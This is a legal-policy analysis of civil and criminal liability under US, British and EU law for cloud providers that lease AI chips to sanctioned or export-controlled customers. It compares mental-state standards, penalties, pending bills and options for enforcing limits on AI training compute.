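BIS can remove much of the uncertainty by writing to a company. Several of the EAR's end-use controls allow the bureau to inform a person individually, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions require a license. In August 2022 the government used one to tell Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, several weeks before BIS published a general rule. The regulations also allow officials to give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

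Such a letter requires the company to get a license for the transactions it describes, whether or not the company knows how the customer will use the chips. The letter is also strong evidence of willfulness in any later criminal case, as OFAC's letters to Gavidel were. Not receiving a letter gives a provider no immunity, because the regulations expressly state that companies must comply without one.

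Other governments can also issue warnings. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysian operators have received advice not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on a US blacklist. One is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers. An operator that ignores this advice has not necessarily broken American law, since a listing restricts only some dealings, but it would find it hard to deny knowing that the customer was a problem.

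### Three levels of liability

The knowledge requirement gives section 744.24 three levels instead of IEEPA's usual two. They can be illustrated with a manager at a foreign data center who leases 761 H100s to a developer with a parent company in Beijing, without a license:

| What the manager knew | Violation of section 744.24? | Possible punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The customer posed as a Japanese company, and its papers looked genuine | No | None under this control |
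| He strongly suspected that the parent was in Beijing, but sincerely believed that cloud leases needed no license | Yes | Civil penalty |
| He knew about the parent and knew that the lease was unlawful without a license | Yes, a willful one | Civil penalty, criminal fine and up to 20 years in prison |

An American provider in the first manager's position would, by contrast, owe a civil penalty under the sanctions rules if the customer were a front for a listed company. Section 744.24 does not penalize a provider that was deceived, presumably because screening for a large group of ordinary Chinese companies is harder than screening for a list of names.

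This leniency can also benefit front companies that deceive their suppliers. Under IEEPA, such a company is liable for causing the supplier's violation. Under section 744.24, the deceived supplier may lack knowledge and so commit no violation for the company to have caused. The government would then need another charge against the company, such as making false statements or intending to evade the controls.

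Other parts of the rule do not require knowledge, including the new license requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries. Sellers who use the exemption for US-headquartered buyers must file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An exporter that honestly but wrongly believes its Malaysian buyer has an American parent has still exported the chips without a required license. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that the government could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge. A chip seller can therefore be strictly liable for the shipment to Malaysia but not for what the data center does with the chips.

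ECRA and the EAR also prohibit causing, aiding, abetting, inducing or permitting a violation. Companies that own no chips, such as a broker who finds Chinese customers for a Malaysian data center or a reseller that buys processor time in bulk, may not be the ones making the transfer, but they can be liable if they help the data center violate section 744.24. The ban has no express mental state requirement, so BIS might argue that an unwitting broker owes a civil penalty. A court might well refuse to treat the helper more harshly than the data center, which is itself liable only if it has knowledge.

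The broad definition of knowledge may also bring the crime closer to the civil violation. Suppose the manager has read section 744.24 and understands that awareness of a high probability is enough to require a license. He strongly suspects that the customer's parent is in Beijing but signs the lease without finding out for certain. He then knows that his suspicion makes the lease unlawful, which arguably satisfies the Bryan standard. Prosecutors would not have to show that he deliberately avoided confirming the facts, as they would under the *Global-Tech* test for willful blindness.

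A defense lawyer could answer that BIS cannot weaken a statutory requirement by defining a term in its regulations. Under *Rehaif*, courts presume that a defendant must know the facts that make otherwise innocent conduct criminal, and a strong suspicion is not quite knowledge. Both arguments are reasonable, and the rule is too new for a court to have chosen between them, so a cautious prosecutor would look for a manager who was certain of the facts.

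Prosecutors may also have trouble proving that a manager understood the rule. He would have to know, at least roughly, that the customer's share of the data center was large enough to make the lease unlawful. He might also honestly misjudge whether two sites are linked or whether a customer's work counts as a recommender system. A false customer name or a false description of the workload would remove most of these doubts, as false papers did in the server cases.

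### The dispute over past deployments

Some Chinese companies were renting advanced chips abroad long before November 2026. Morrison Foerster writes that the government made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those earlier arrangements. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and states that companies already needed a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" entities with headquarters in China. If "for" covers chips that a Malaysian operator owns and a Chinese company uses, some of the earlier arrangements were unlawful.

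Wiley's lawyers take the opposite view, concluding from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access to users in places where sending the chips would require a license. Baker McKenzie is slightly more cautious, writing that BIS had not "broadly" regulated remote access and citing the 2025 guidance as a qualification.

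The providers seem to have the better argument for ordinary rentals. BIS describes its rule as "establishing new restrictions", and giving operators 90 days to continue the rentals would make little sense if they were already illegal. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a remote customer never receives the chips. BIS has a stronger case against a data center built for a single Chinese tenant. If the tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled every machine, a court might regard the nominal owner as an intermediary.

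Even if BIS is right about the law, it would struggle to punish companies for ordinary rentals in the past. They could claim that they lacked fair notice, as ExxonMobil did, and they could cite a published opinion, while ExxonMobil could cite only silence. Courts sometimes defer to an agency's interpretation of its own ambiguous regulations, but the Supreme Court warned in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) against deferring to a new interpretation that creates unfair surprise. A criminal case would be even harder, because a manager who relied on BIS's opinion in 2024 did not know that he was breaking the law, and an explanation the government published two years later is not evidence that he did.

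Relying on the old opinions would not excuse smuggling. ABC News reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China and that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it is investigating "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia. The 2009 opinion helps the company considerably if it only rented out chips in Southeast Asia, but is irrelevant if it sent the hardware to China or lied about where it was.

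### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct approach, a bill that would let BIS control remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025 and told Congress that the existing "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and sent it to the Senate, whose Banking Committee handles export controls. Baker McKenzie doubted that the bill was important enough to get ordinary floor time but thought its broad support might allow the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. In mid-November, ABC News still reported only that the bill had passed the House, while senators pursued other bills on licenses for chip sales and on tracking the chips.

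Someone challenging the new rule might cite the bill to argue that if Congress needs to give BIS power over remote access, BIS did not have that power in November. The argument is not especially strong, since courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, and ECRA already lets BIS control changes in an item's end use. There are also few ways to bring such a challenge, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute under which companies usually sue agencies. A court might therefore first consider the question when a provider defends itself against a penalty.

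The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from somewhere other than where the item is. This definition covers items in the United States, so the bill would close the apparent gap for data centers there. Before any ban could take effect, the Commerce Secretary would have to determine that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and BIS would have to write regulations. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

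The bill would amend ECRA's penalty section in several places without changing the amounts:

| Part of 50 U.S.C. § 4819 | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Covers export control documents, reports, and statements made to bring about an export | Covers any document or report, and statements made to bring about remote access |
| Civil penalties | BIS may bar a violator from exporting | BIS may also bar it from using or providing remote access |
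| Consequences of a conviction | Loss of export privileges for up to ten years | Loss of remote access privileges as well |
| Mental state for the crime | Willfulness | Willfulness |

The ban on providing remote access could be the most serious of these for a cloud company. A company that lost its right to export could keep renting out the processors it already had. Under the bill, BIS could use a civil case to stop it from serving foreign customers altogether, without proving willfulness. The change on false statements would help with customers who deceive their providers. A Chinese developer that opened an account under a false name could be liable even though the provider was not, because it didn't know.

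The definition also contains an unusual list of mental states, covering access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The drafters probably had the provider's state of mind in view, although the words literally describe that of the foreign person who logs in. It is hard to imagine someone negligently training an AI model on another company's servers. If courts agree, a provider could owe a civil penalty for carelessly letting in a barred customer, but not if it took reasonable care. This would put civil liability between IEEPA's strict standard and the knowledge that section 744.24 requires.

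A company could object that the bill is unclear about whose negligence counts. The House was more explicit about criminal punishment, ending the definition by providing that nothing in it lowers the mental state "required to be proven for criminal liability". A prosecutor would therefore still have to prove that the provider acted willfully.

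## How Britain and the European Union divide civil and criminal liability

American prosecutors have to prove willfulness before a court can imprison anyone for violating sanctions. In Britain and the European Union, a person can go to prison without knowing that any sanctions law applied. An international agreement against certain AI projects would depend on national laws like these for enforcement, so countries that signed the same agreement might punish the same lease of computing power very differently.

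### Britain's 2022 reform

The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, is the counterpart of OFAC and imposes fines under section 146 of the *Policing and Crime Act 2017*. Originally, OFSI had to be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that a company had breached sanctions and "knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect" that it was doing so.

British sanctions regulations generally use the same phrase to define the crime. Until 2022, a civil fine and a criminal conviction therefore required much the same state of mind. The main difference was that a prosecutor had to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

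Parliament separated civil from criminal liability in March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Section 54 of the *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* removed the knowledge condition for civil penalties. It also provides that when OFSI decides whether someone has breached a sanctions rule, any requirement for the person "to have known, suspected or believed any matter is to be ignored". Regulation Tomorrow's *The Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022* (2022) notes that the change applies to breaches from June 15, 2022 and that observers saw it as bringing OFSI's powers closer to OFAC's.

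The British rule is stricter than the American one in one respect. OFAC had to show that Epsilon had reason to know its car stereos were going to Iran, because the Iran regulations require it. OFSI would have to disregard the same requirement in a British regulation when deciding whether to impose a fine. A provider that rented processors to a reseller in Dubai could therefore owe a British fine even if nothing suggested that the reseller was serving a listed developer.

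The maximum fine is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is higher, according to Brodies' *Economic Crime (Transparency and Enforcement) Act 2022*. For a £40 million lease, that is £20 million, so a provider could pay the maximum and still keep half of what the barred customer had paid, though its costs might use up that half. OFSI confirmed in January 2026 that it would seek to raise the maximum to £2 million or the full value of the breach, according to the law firm Ashurst. Parliament would have to legislate for this, and Baker McKenzie's *UK Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation expands enforcement powers* predicted a bill shortly.

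OFSI changed its penalty guidance in February 2026 without waiting for Parliament. It now places each case on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the breach with the company's conduct. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the starting point for a third-level case is 75 percent of the maximum, which would be £15 million for the £40 million lease. What the company knew or intended still affects the amount, according to Ropes & Gray's *OFSI updates transparency incentives and strategic focus in sanctions enforcement*. OFAC's finding that a case is "egregious" works in a similar way.

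OFSI enforces only financial sanctions, which may or may not cover rented computing. These sanctions forbid giving a listed company "economic resources", meaning assets other than money that it could use to obtain money, goods or services. A developer could use rented processors to build a product and sell it, which suggests they count. A provider could answer that it supplied a service, not an asset, but this may not help it much, because a separate British office enforces trade sanctions, including bans on services. Section 17A of the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, reproduced by Better Regulation, lets ministers create fines for breaching trade sanctions, also regardless of what the violator knew.

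### Apple's payments to a Russian streaming service

In the summer of 2022, Apple's Irish distribution subsidiary instructed a British bank to pay £635,618.75 to Okko, a Russian video-streaming service. Okko's owner was on the British sanctions list. In March 2026 OFSI fined the subsidiary £390,000, according to OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026).

According to Conventus Law's *OFSI's latest enforcement actions emphasise the importance of effective due diligence*, the company reported the payments itself in October 2022, after realizing that they might be unlawful. OFSI reduced the fine by 35 percent from £600,000 because the company reported the payments and settled. The £600,000 was 60 percent of the maximum, which was £1 million because half the value of the payments was less than that.

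Apple's subsidiary had also paid Okko twice before June 15, 2022, when Okko belonged to Sberbank, a Russian bank that was on the list too. OFSI did not fine the subsidiary for those payments because they came before the strict rule took effect.

Apple's subsidiary had relied on an outside firm to screen the people it paid, and the screening failed. The law firm Duane Morris reports that OFSI still held the subsidiary responsible because it had issued the payments. A cloud company that hires a contractor to check its customers would likely be held responsible too. It might also face a British fine even if it is a foreign company. Apple's subsidiary is Irish, and the bank connected its payments to Britain.

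OFSI fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 for a similar failure. In February 2023 the bank processed 24 payments totaling £77,383 through the account of a man on the sanctions list. He had opened it with a British passport that spelled his name differently from the list. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) draws lessons from the case about weak screening, escalation and training. Financial Reporter's *Bank of Scotland fined £160,000 for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* cites an unnamed source who identified the customer as Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former senior Russian official whom a court sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2025.

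OFSI does not often impose such fines. Apple's was the fifteenth since OFSI gained the power in 2017, and the third largest, according to Steptoe's *OFSI makes first use of new settlement mechanism*. A strict law can have little effect on a large company if the regulator rarely uses it.

### What British prosecutors have to prove

The 2022 reform left the test for criminal liability unchanged. For the main financial sanctions offenses, prosecutors must still show that the defendant knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that he was committing the prohibited act, such as making economic resources available to a listed company.

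In *R v Lane and Letts* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a person can have "reasonable cause to suspect" something without actually suspecting it, if a reasonable person with the same information would have suspected it. The defendants were a couple accused under a terrorism statute of sending money to their son in Syria when they had reasonable cause to suspect that it might be used for terrorism. A court would probably read the same words in the sanctions regulations the same way.

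The British threshold for prison is therefore close to the American threshold for fining Epsilon. Evidence like the distributor's website could support a criminal conviction in Britain, though jurors would have to be sure of the defendant's guilt.

Not knowing the sanctions law is no defense in Britain. In 2017, Parliament raised the maximum sentence for breaching EU financial sanctions, which then applied in Britain, from two years to seven, according to 2 Hare Court's *The Policing and Crime Act 2017*. The current Russia regulations set maximum sentences of seven years for financial offenses and ten for trade offenses. British prosecutors rarely bring these cases, so a manager at a cloud company who broke the law could face a long sentence but, judging by recent practice, would be unlikely to be prosecuted.

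### Directive 2024/1226

The European Union adopts sanctions centrally, but its member states enforce them. Those states used to differ over whether a violation was a crime. *Directive (EU) 2024/1226* set minimum rules, which any state may exceed.

Article 3(1) requires states to make intentional sanctions violations a crime. It covers making economic resources available to a listed company, trading in prohibited goods and providing prohibited services, though states may exempt violations worth less than €10,000. Under Article 3(3), trading in prohibited goods must be a crime "also if committed with serious negligence", at least for military goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU's dual-use list includes high-performance computers, so it probably covers many AI servers.

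A European company that sells such servers to a barred buyer through serious negligence therefore commits a crime. The law is less clear if the company rents them out. Article 3(3) also applies to "other services relating to those goods", and a prosecutor could argue that renting out a server is such a service. The company would reply that those words refer to work such as repair and installation. The directive has a separate category for services in general, where it requires states to punish only intentional violations. Since October 2025, EU sanctions have banned the supply of high-performance computing services to Russian companies, and that ban fits more naturally into the general category. European law may thus treat careless renting more leniently than careless selling.

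The directive does not define serious negligence, leaving its meaning to national law. *Implementing EU Sanctions Through Criminal Law* (2026) examines Slovakia's definition. Since August 2025, the Slovak criminal code has covered a person who breaches a duty "in a particularly indifferent manner or in a seriously careless way". The maximum sentence for doing so when trading military or dual-use goods worth at least €10,000 is five years in prison. Typical examples in the article include companies that disregard obvious warning signs or never set up mandatory compliance checks. A court would also consider the defendant's profession, so an export lawyer could be seriously negligent where a new salesperson was merely careless. Lithuania made negligent violations criminal without adding a separate category of serious negligence.

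"Intentional" can also cover more than an American reader would expect. In Slovak law, a person who foresees a result as possible and is reconciled to it acts with "indirect intent". A sales manager who thinks a customer may well be a listed developer, and accepts that, could be guilty of an intentional crime. Under American definitions he would be reckless about the facts, and prosecutors would still have to prove that he knew the lease was unlawful.

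Unlike fines in the United States and Britain, the directive's fines for companies need not depend on the value of the contract. For most intentional violations, each state must set a maximum fine of at least 5 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or at least €40 million, whichever the state chooses. For a cloud company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be at least €5 billion in a country that chose the percentage, but could be as low as €40 million in one that chose the fixed amount. The directive sets no such figures for serious negligence and requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

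A company is liable if someone in a leading position commits the offense for its benefit, or if poor supervision by such a person allowed a subordinate to commit it. An American company can be liable for what any employee does on the job, even if its managers supervised him well.

The directive does not create a separate civil tier, and the EU's main Russia regulations rule out strict liability. They protect people from liability "of any kind" if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would violate the sanctions. If a front company deceived a provider with convincing forged papers, the provider would owe nothing in the EU, but OFAC and OFSI could both fine it.

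### How far member states have complied

Every member state except Denmark, which has an opt-out, had until May 20, 2025 to put the directive into national law. Wahl (2025), in *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive*, reports that the European Commission, which enforces EU law, began proceedings against 18 of those 26 states on July 24, 2025.

O'Kane's *EU member state transposition of the EU sanctions criminalisation directive* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Commission had closed several of these cases, including Germany's. Italy, Czechia, Hungary and Malta had passed laws, but their cases were still open. The Commission's *June infringements package* (2026) singles out Spain, France and Austria, which had not reported full measures more than a year after the deadline. The Commission gave them two months to respond, after which it might take them to court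 and ask for financial penalties.

The European Union did not get uniform criminal laws on time, even though it has a common court and the power to seek fines from its members. An AI agreement between countries without such institutions would probably do worse, and providers could move their business to the countries slowest to act.

### One lease under three systems

| | United States (IEEPA) | Britain (financial sanctions) | European Union |
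|---|---|---|---|
| Mental state for a civil fine | None, unless the particular rule requires one | None, even if the rule mentions one | Under the main Russia rules, at least reasonable cause to suspect a violation |
| Mental state for the crime | Willfulness | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect | Intent; serious negligence for military and dual-use goods |
| Does ignorance of the law excuse? | Yes for the crime, no for the fine | No | Varies; in Germany, only if the mistake was unavoidable |
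| Maximum civil fine | $377,700 or twice the transaction | £1 million or half the breach | Set by each state |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 7 years | At least 5 years for intentional violations worth €100,000 or more |
| Maximum criminal fine for a company | $1 million, or twice the gain | Unlimited | At least 5% of turnover or €40 million; states may make it non-criminal |

Suppose a sales manager leases processors for 40 million in the local currency to a month-old company with no website. The company's engineers write to the support desk from the email addresses of a sanctioned AI developer. The manager sees the messages and does nothing. He sincerely believes that no law restricts renting out computing power, but sanctions forbid the lease in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

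In the United States, the manager has not committed a crime, because he did not know his conduct was unlawful. His company owes a civil penalty of up to $80 million, and OFAC would count his indifference to the emails against the company.

The same manager could go to prison in Britain. The emails gave him reasonable cause to suspect who the customer was, and his belief about the law is irrelevant. If rented processors count as economic resources, OFSI could also fine his company up to £20 million.

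The result in the EU depends on what he thought when he saw the emails. If he realized that the customer was probably the listed developer and accepted that, a Slovak court could find indirect intent. If he gave the emails no thought, he was at most seriously negligent, and the directive's minimum rules make serious negligence a crime only if the lease counts as a service relating to dual-use goods. A German court would excuse his mistake about the law only if he could not have avoided it, and he could have asked a lawyer. His company could not easily claim that it had no reasonable cause to suspect a violation, so it would probably owe a fine in any case.

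These differences could also affect extradition, which countries usually allow only for conduct that is a crime in both places. If the manager had returned to the United States before British prosecutors charged him, his lawyers could argue that he did not know he was breaking the law, so an American court should refuse to send him back. The argument might fail, since courts do not normally require the two countries' offenses to match exactly, but a manager who knew he was breaking the law could not make it.

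## Whether cloud providers should face the same split

Britain and the European Union can imprison people whom an American court would have to acquit, so lawmakers writing rules for computing power could choose a threshold for criminal liability other than willfulness. How well IEEPA's two tiers would work for cloud providers depends partly on how closely leasing processors resembles the sales that courts and regulators have already handled.

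### How a lease compares with earlier cases

| Supplier | What it could see | How technical the rule was | Notice it had | What the rule guarded against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | A distributor's website that listed only dealers in Iran | A trade ban with a clause on third countries | A warning letter before the last five shipments | Trade with Iran |
| ExxonMobil | Sechin signing the contracts | Whether a signature is a service | No warning; officials had distinguished Sechin from his company | Support for Russia's leaders |
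| SAP | Where its downloads went, once it checked | A trade ban | Its own audits, from 2006 | Iran's access to technology |
| Cadence | University email addresses, hardware on a campus | A name on a list | A colleague's email on the day of the listing | Nuclear weapons research |
| A provider that supplies a barred AI project | The payer, login locations, chips and hours used | A name on a list, or a limit on computing power | Depends on the regulator | Disputed, possibly a catastrophe |

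Lawmakers could bar an AI project because of who runs it or what it does. If the government lists a developer by name, a provider can search the list, though a front company may still deceive it. If the law forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size, the provider has to know something about its customers' work. Fining a provider without proof of intent is easier to defend when the ban applies to named developers.

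Judges have mostly interpreted "willfully" without regard to the gravity of the harm. They required proof that the defendant knew his conduct was illegal both for a man who sold pistols and for one who wired money to Iran. Cadence's customer supported simulations of nuclear explosions, according to BIS, but the elements of the crime were the same as for an illegal export of car stereos. If a dangerous AI project justifies a lower standard, legislators will have to write it into the law.

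### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues argued for regulating AI through cloud companies. They wanted providers to secure the systems they host, keep records on large customers, verify what those customers do and act against violations. Their main example was the now-revoked Biden order on reporting AI training, but their technical argument does not depend on it. They argued that a provider can usually tell how much computing power a job has used, and whether the job trains a new model or runs an existing one, without reading the customer's code or data.

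The amount is fairly easy to estimate. If a customer rents 2,400 H100 chips for a year and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed, the total is:

2,400 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records. It can estimate the 40 percent from how much electricity the chips use.

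The type of work is harder to identify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, but say it is unclear how hard it would be to monitor what people do with finished models. A provider could therefore comply with a limit on training much more easily than with a ban on, say, using AI to automate AI research.

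Even for training, a provider sees only its own machines, so it cannot tell whether a customer that stays under the limit is renting more elsewhere.

### Fines and the reward for not looking

If the government had to prove that a provider knew it was supplying a barred project before fining it, the provider would have a reason to learn as little as possible about a profitable customer. Strict liability is supposed to remove that reason, but whether it does depends on the size of the fine.

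Take the $40 million lease that costs $28 million to perform. Suppose that one in every 100 customers for such leases is a front for a barred project, that a $40,000 investigation exposes four fronts out of five, and that the government eventually catches half of all violations. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentives work. The investigation exposes a front in 0.8 percent of cases. When it does, the provider loses $12 million in profit and avoids a fine that it had an even chance of paying. If F is the fine, the investigation is worth its cost only when:

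0.008 × (0.5 × F − $12 million) > $40,000

The fine therefore has to exceed $34 million. Under OFAC's guidelines, the base penalty for an unreported violation of this size is $377,700 if the case is not egregious and $80 million if it is. With the smaller penalty, the provider would still be better off not looking. Whether a case is egregious depends largely on the company's state of mind, so whether the fine is large enough does too.

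Lawmakers could avoid this problem by tying the fine to what the customer paid. A provider that skipped the required checks might owe the full $40 million it received. One that completed them and was still deceived might owe only its $12 million profit from the violation. With the same invented figures, a provider that never investigates would pay an average of $200,000 in fines per customer. One that always investigates would lose an average of $148,000 per customer, counting investigations, lost profits and an occasional fine.

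Another option is to protect careful companies completely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill about developers, would shield a company from liability for critical harms if it published its safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A similar shield would give cloud companies more certainty. But a provider deceived by a front company would keep its profit, and the government would again have to prove the provider's state of mind.

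### Privacy, refused customers and small firms

Hospitals, law firms and banks keep confidential data in the cloud. A provider that can be fined regardless of fault may want to inspect its customers' work more closely than the law requires, and a rule about what customers do with their models would give it more reason to. Federal law also generally prohibits providers that serve the public from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, so a reporting duty would need its own exception. Checking records of payments, chips and hours is less intrusive than inspecting code, which is another reason to base the ban on names and quantities.

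Strict liability can also lead companies to turn away lawful customers. Renting out one H100 for a month at two dollars an hour brings in about $1,440, of which perhaps $430 is profit. Suppose a provider believes that one in 500 customers from some country is a front, that the government would catch half of them, and that each one caught would bring the maximum fine of $377,700. The expected fine is then about $378 per customer, which is most of the profit. OFAC would probably seek much less for such a small sale, but a cautious company might plan for the maximum and stop serving the country. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer businesses for similar reasons.

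The checks themselves would be expensive for small firms. A $40,000 investigation is 0.1% of a $40 million lease, but a seventh of the roughly $280,000 that 16 H100s earn in a year. Scher and colleagues exempt groups of chips no more powerful than 16 H100s from their monitoring, partly to spare hobbyists. Raising that limit to near the roughly 760 H100s in BIS's remote access rule would exempt most small providers.

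These objections are reasons to limit the civil tier to large leases and to publish a list of barred projects. They are weaker reasons to require proof of intent, because a company that signs a $40 million contract can afford to find out who the other party is.

### Is renting out processors "apparently innocent conduct"?

A cloud company's lawyers would argue that leasing chips fits the exception Stevens described in *Bryan*, for technical laws that could trap people engaged in "apparently innocent conduct". The chips look the same whoever uses them, and a rule that sets a limit measured in "total processing performance" is at least as technical as the ban on splitting bank deposits in *Ratzlaf*.

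Prosecutors can answer with another line of cases. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), a company had shipped sulfuric acid and another dangerous acid without describing them as corrosive on the shipping papers. The law punished anyone who "knowingly" violated the shipping regulations. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove the company knew about the regulation, because anyone who handles dangerous acid should expect regulation. The Court added that pencils, dental floss and paper clips might be different. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), it declined to treat ordinary guns like acid and hand grenades, partly because millions of people lawfully own guns and partly because the offense carried up to ten years in prison.

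Processors are closer to the pencils than to the acid, since nothing about them would lead the person renting them out to expect regulation, but the customer's identity can. A manager who leases 2,400 chips to a developer he knows is on a government list has good reason to expect a rule about it. He has much less reason if he leases the same chips to an unlisted company and misjudges whether two data centers count as one.

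The Bryan standard already protects both managers from conviction for an honest mistake, because it requires knowledge that the lease is unlawful. The specific-duty standard would help only someone who knows that the lease is unlawful but is wrong about the reason. Suppose a manager thinks a lease is unlawful because his customer is under sanctions. The customer is not under sanctions, but it has a parent company in Beijing and the lease exceeds the limit in section 744.24. If he knew about the parent company, he is probably guilty under the Bryan standard, though he could cite Easterbrook's opinion in *Pulungan*. Under the specific-duty standard he would be acquitted, which is hard to justify because he believed that the government had forbidden the lease and signed it anyway.

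The best argument on the other side is that the rules are complex. If they change several times a year, a manager may vaguely sense that part of a deal is irregular, and a jury could mistake that for knowledge that the lease is illegal. Congress could reduce this danger by replacing "willfully" with "knowing that the supply is unlawful". Those words would also settle the dispute between Stevens and Scalia, because knowing about a tax fraud or parking violation would no longer be enough to convict. A regulator that wants to be certain can send the provider a notice letter, which would satisfy even the specific-duty standard.

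### Recklessness and the scale of the harm

Many people who worry about advanced AI think that willfulness is too strict a requirement for criminal liability. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. If one illegal training run had even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, far more than most crimes cause. On this view, supplying computing power to that run while suspecting it was illegal would seem worse than many crimes that people go to prison for.

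Congress has punished conduct that was less than willful before, when it feared a catastrophe. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who discloses restricted nuclear data with intent to injure the United States can receive a life sentence. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the disclosure will injure the country or help a foreign nation can still receive up to ten years.

The Clean Water Act goes further and allows up to one year in prison for negligence on a first conviction. Edward Hanousek supervised a rock-quarrying project beside a railroad in Alaska. In 1994, while he was at home, a contractor's backhoe struck an oil pipeline that workers had left unprotected, and oil spilled into the Skagway River. A jury convicted him of negligent discharge, the judge sentenced him to six months in prison, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in *United States v. Hanousek* (1999). His case shows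 that such a law can make managers careful but can seem harsh when someone else does the damage, even with a maximum sentence one-twentieth of IEEPA's.

A practical weakness of the argument from catastrophe is that it depends on a probability no jury could determine, and a legal limit will not match the danger closely. Scher and colleagues propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a level at which they do not expect models to be dangerous with current methods. They set it low to allow for better algorithms, and some existing models already exceed it. A provider that supplies a run slightly above the limit has probably endangered nobody. This does not make the ban unwise, but a manager could receive 20 years in prison for a run that only crossed into a margin of safety. Lawmakers could set a higher limit for prison than for fines.

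A recklessness standard would also reach fewer of the providers who avoid looking than its supporters may expect, because it requires awareness of the risk. Salespeople who never see login records or ownership searches are not reckless, and the threat of prison gives them another reason to stay uninformed. Employees might also stop putting their suspicions in writing, since an email like "this customer looks like a front" would prove that its readers knew of the risk. A civil fine that applies regardless of state of mind has neither effect, and a separate offense of deliberately skipping a required check would cover managers who keep their staff uninformed.

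### The 2025 order against regulatory crimes

Federal policy currently leans against criminally punishing people who did not know the rules. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14294*, signed on May 9, 2025, declares that criminal enforcement of regulations "is disfavored". It recommends prosecution mainly for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a regulation requires, choose not to comply, and cause or risk substantial public harm. For regulatory offenses that require no guilty state of mind, it says agencies should consider civil or administrative penalties instead. IEEPA already divides civil and criminal penalties in roughly this way.

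Under the order, agencies should also state, in the text of any new rule with criminal consequences, which mental state applies to each element of the offense. For computing power, the elements would include the customer's identity, the amount supplied and the lack of a license. Such a statement in section 744.24 would have resolved several of the questions about what a data center manager has to know.

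Under the order, an agency deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors should consider the harm, the defendant's potential gain, any specialized knowledge he had of the industry, and evidence that he knew his conduct was unlawful. A cloud executive's potential gain and knowledge of the industry would both favor referral. A salaried engineer would have less to gain, so at least that factor would count less against him.

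The order has large exceptions. It does not apply to the enforcement of laws or regulations "related to national security or defense", which almost certainly covers sanctions under IEEPA and export controls on AI chips. It defines a criminal regulatory offense as a federal regulation that carries a criminal penalty, so the order would not cover a ban that Congress wrote into a statute. It also gives defendants no rights enforceable in court. The order would matter most if Congress let a civilian agency define barred projects by regulation for public safety reasons, and even then the government could argue that superintelligence is a national security matter.

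A later president could also withdraw it. Trump issued a similar order in his first term, and the Biden administration revoked it (Bragg, McQuaid and Reynolds, 2025, *Key Insights on President Trump's Executive Order*).

### What current proposals require

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities across most tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on other advanced systems, which a summary of the bill defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A customer with 2,400 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about four months.

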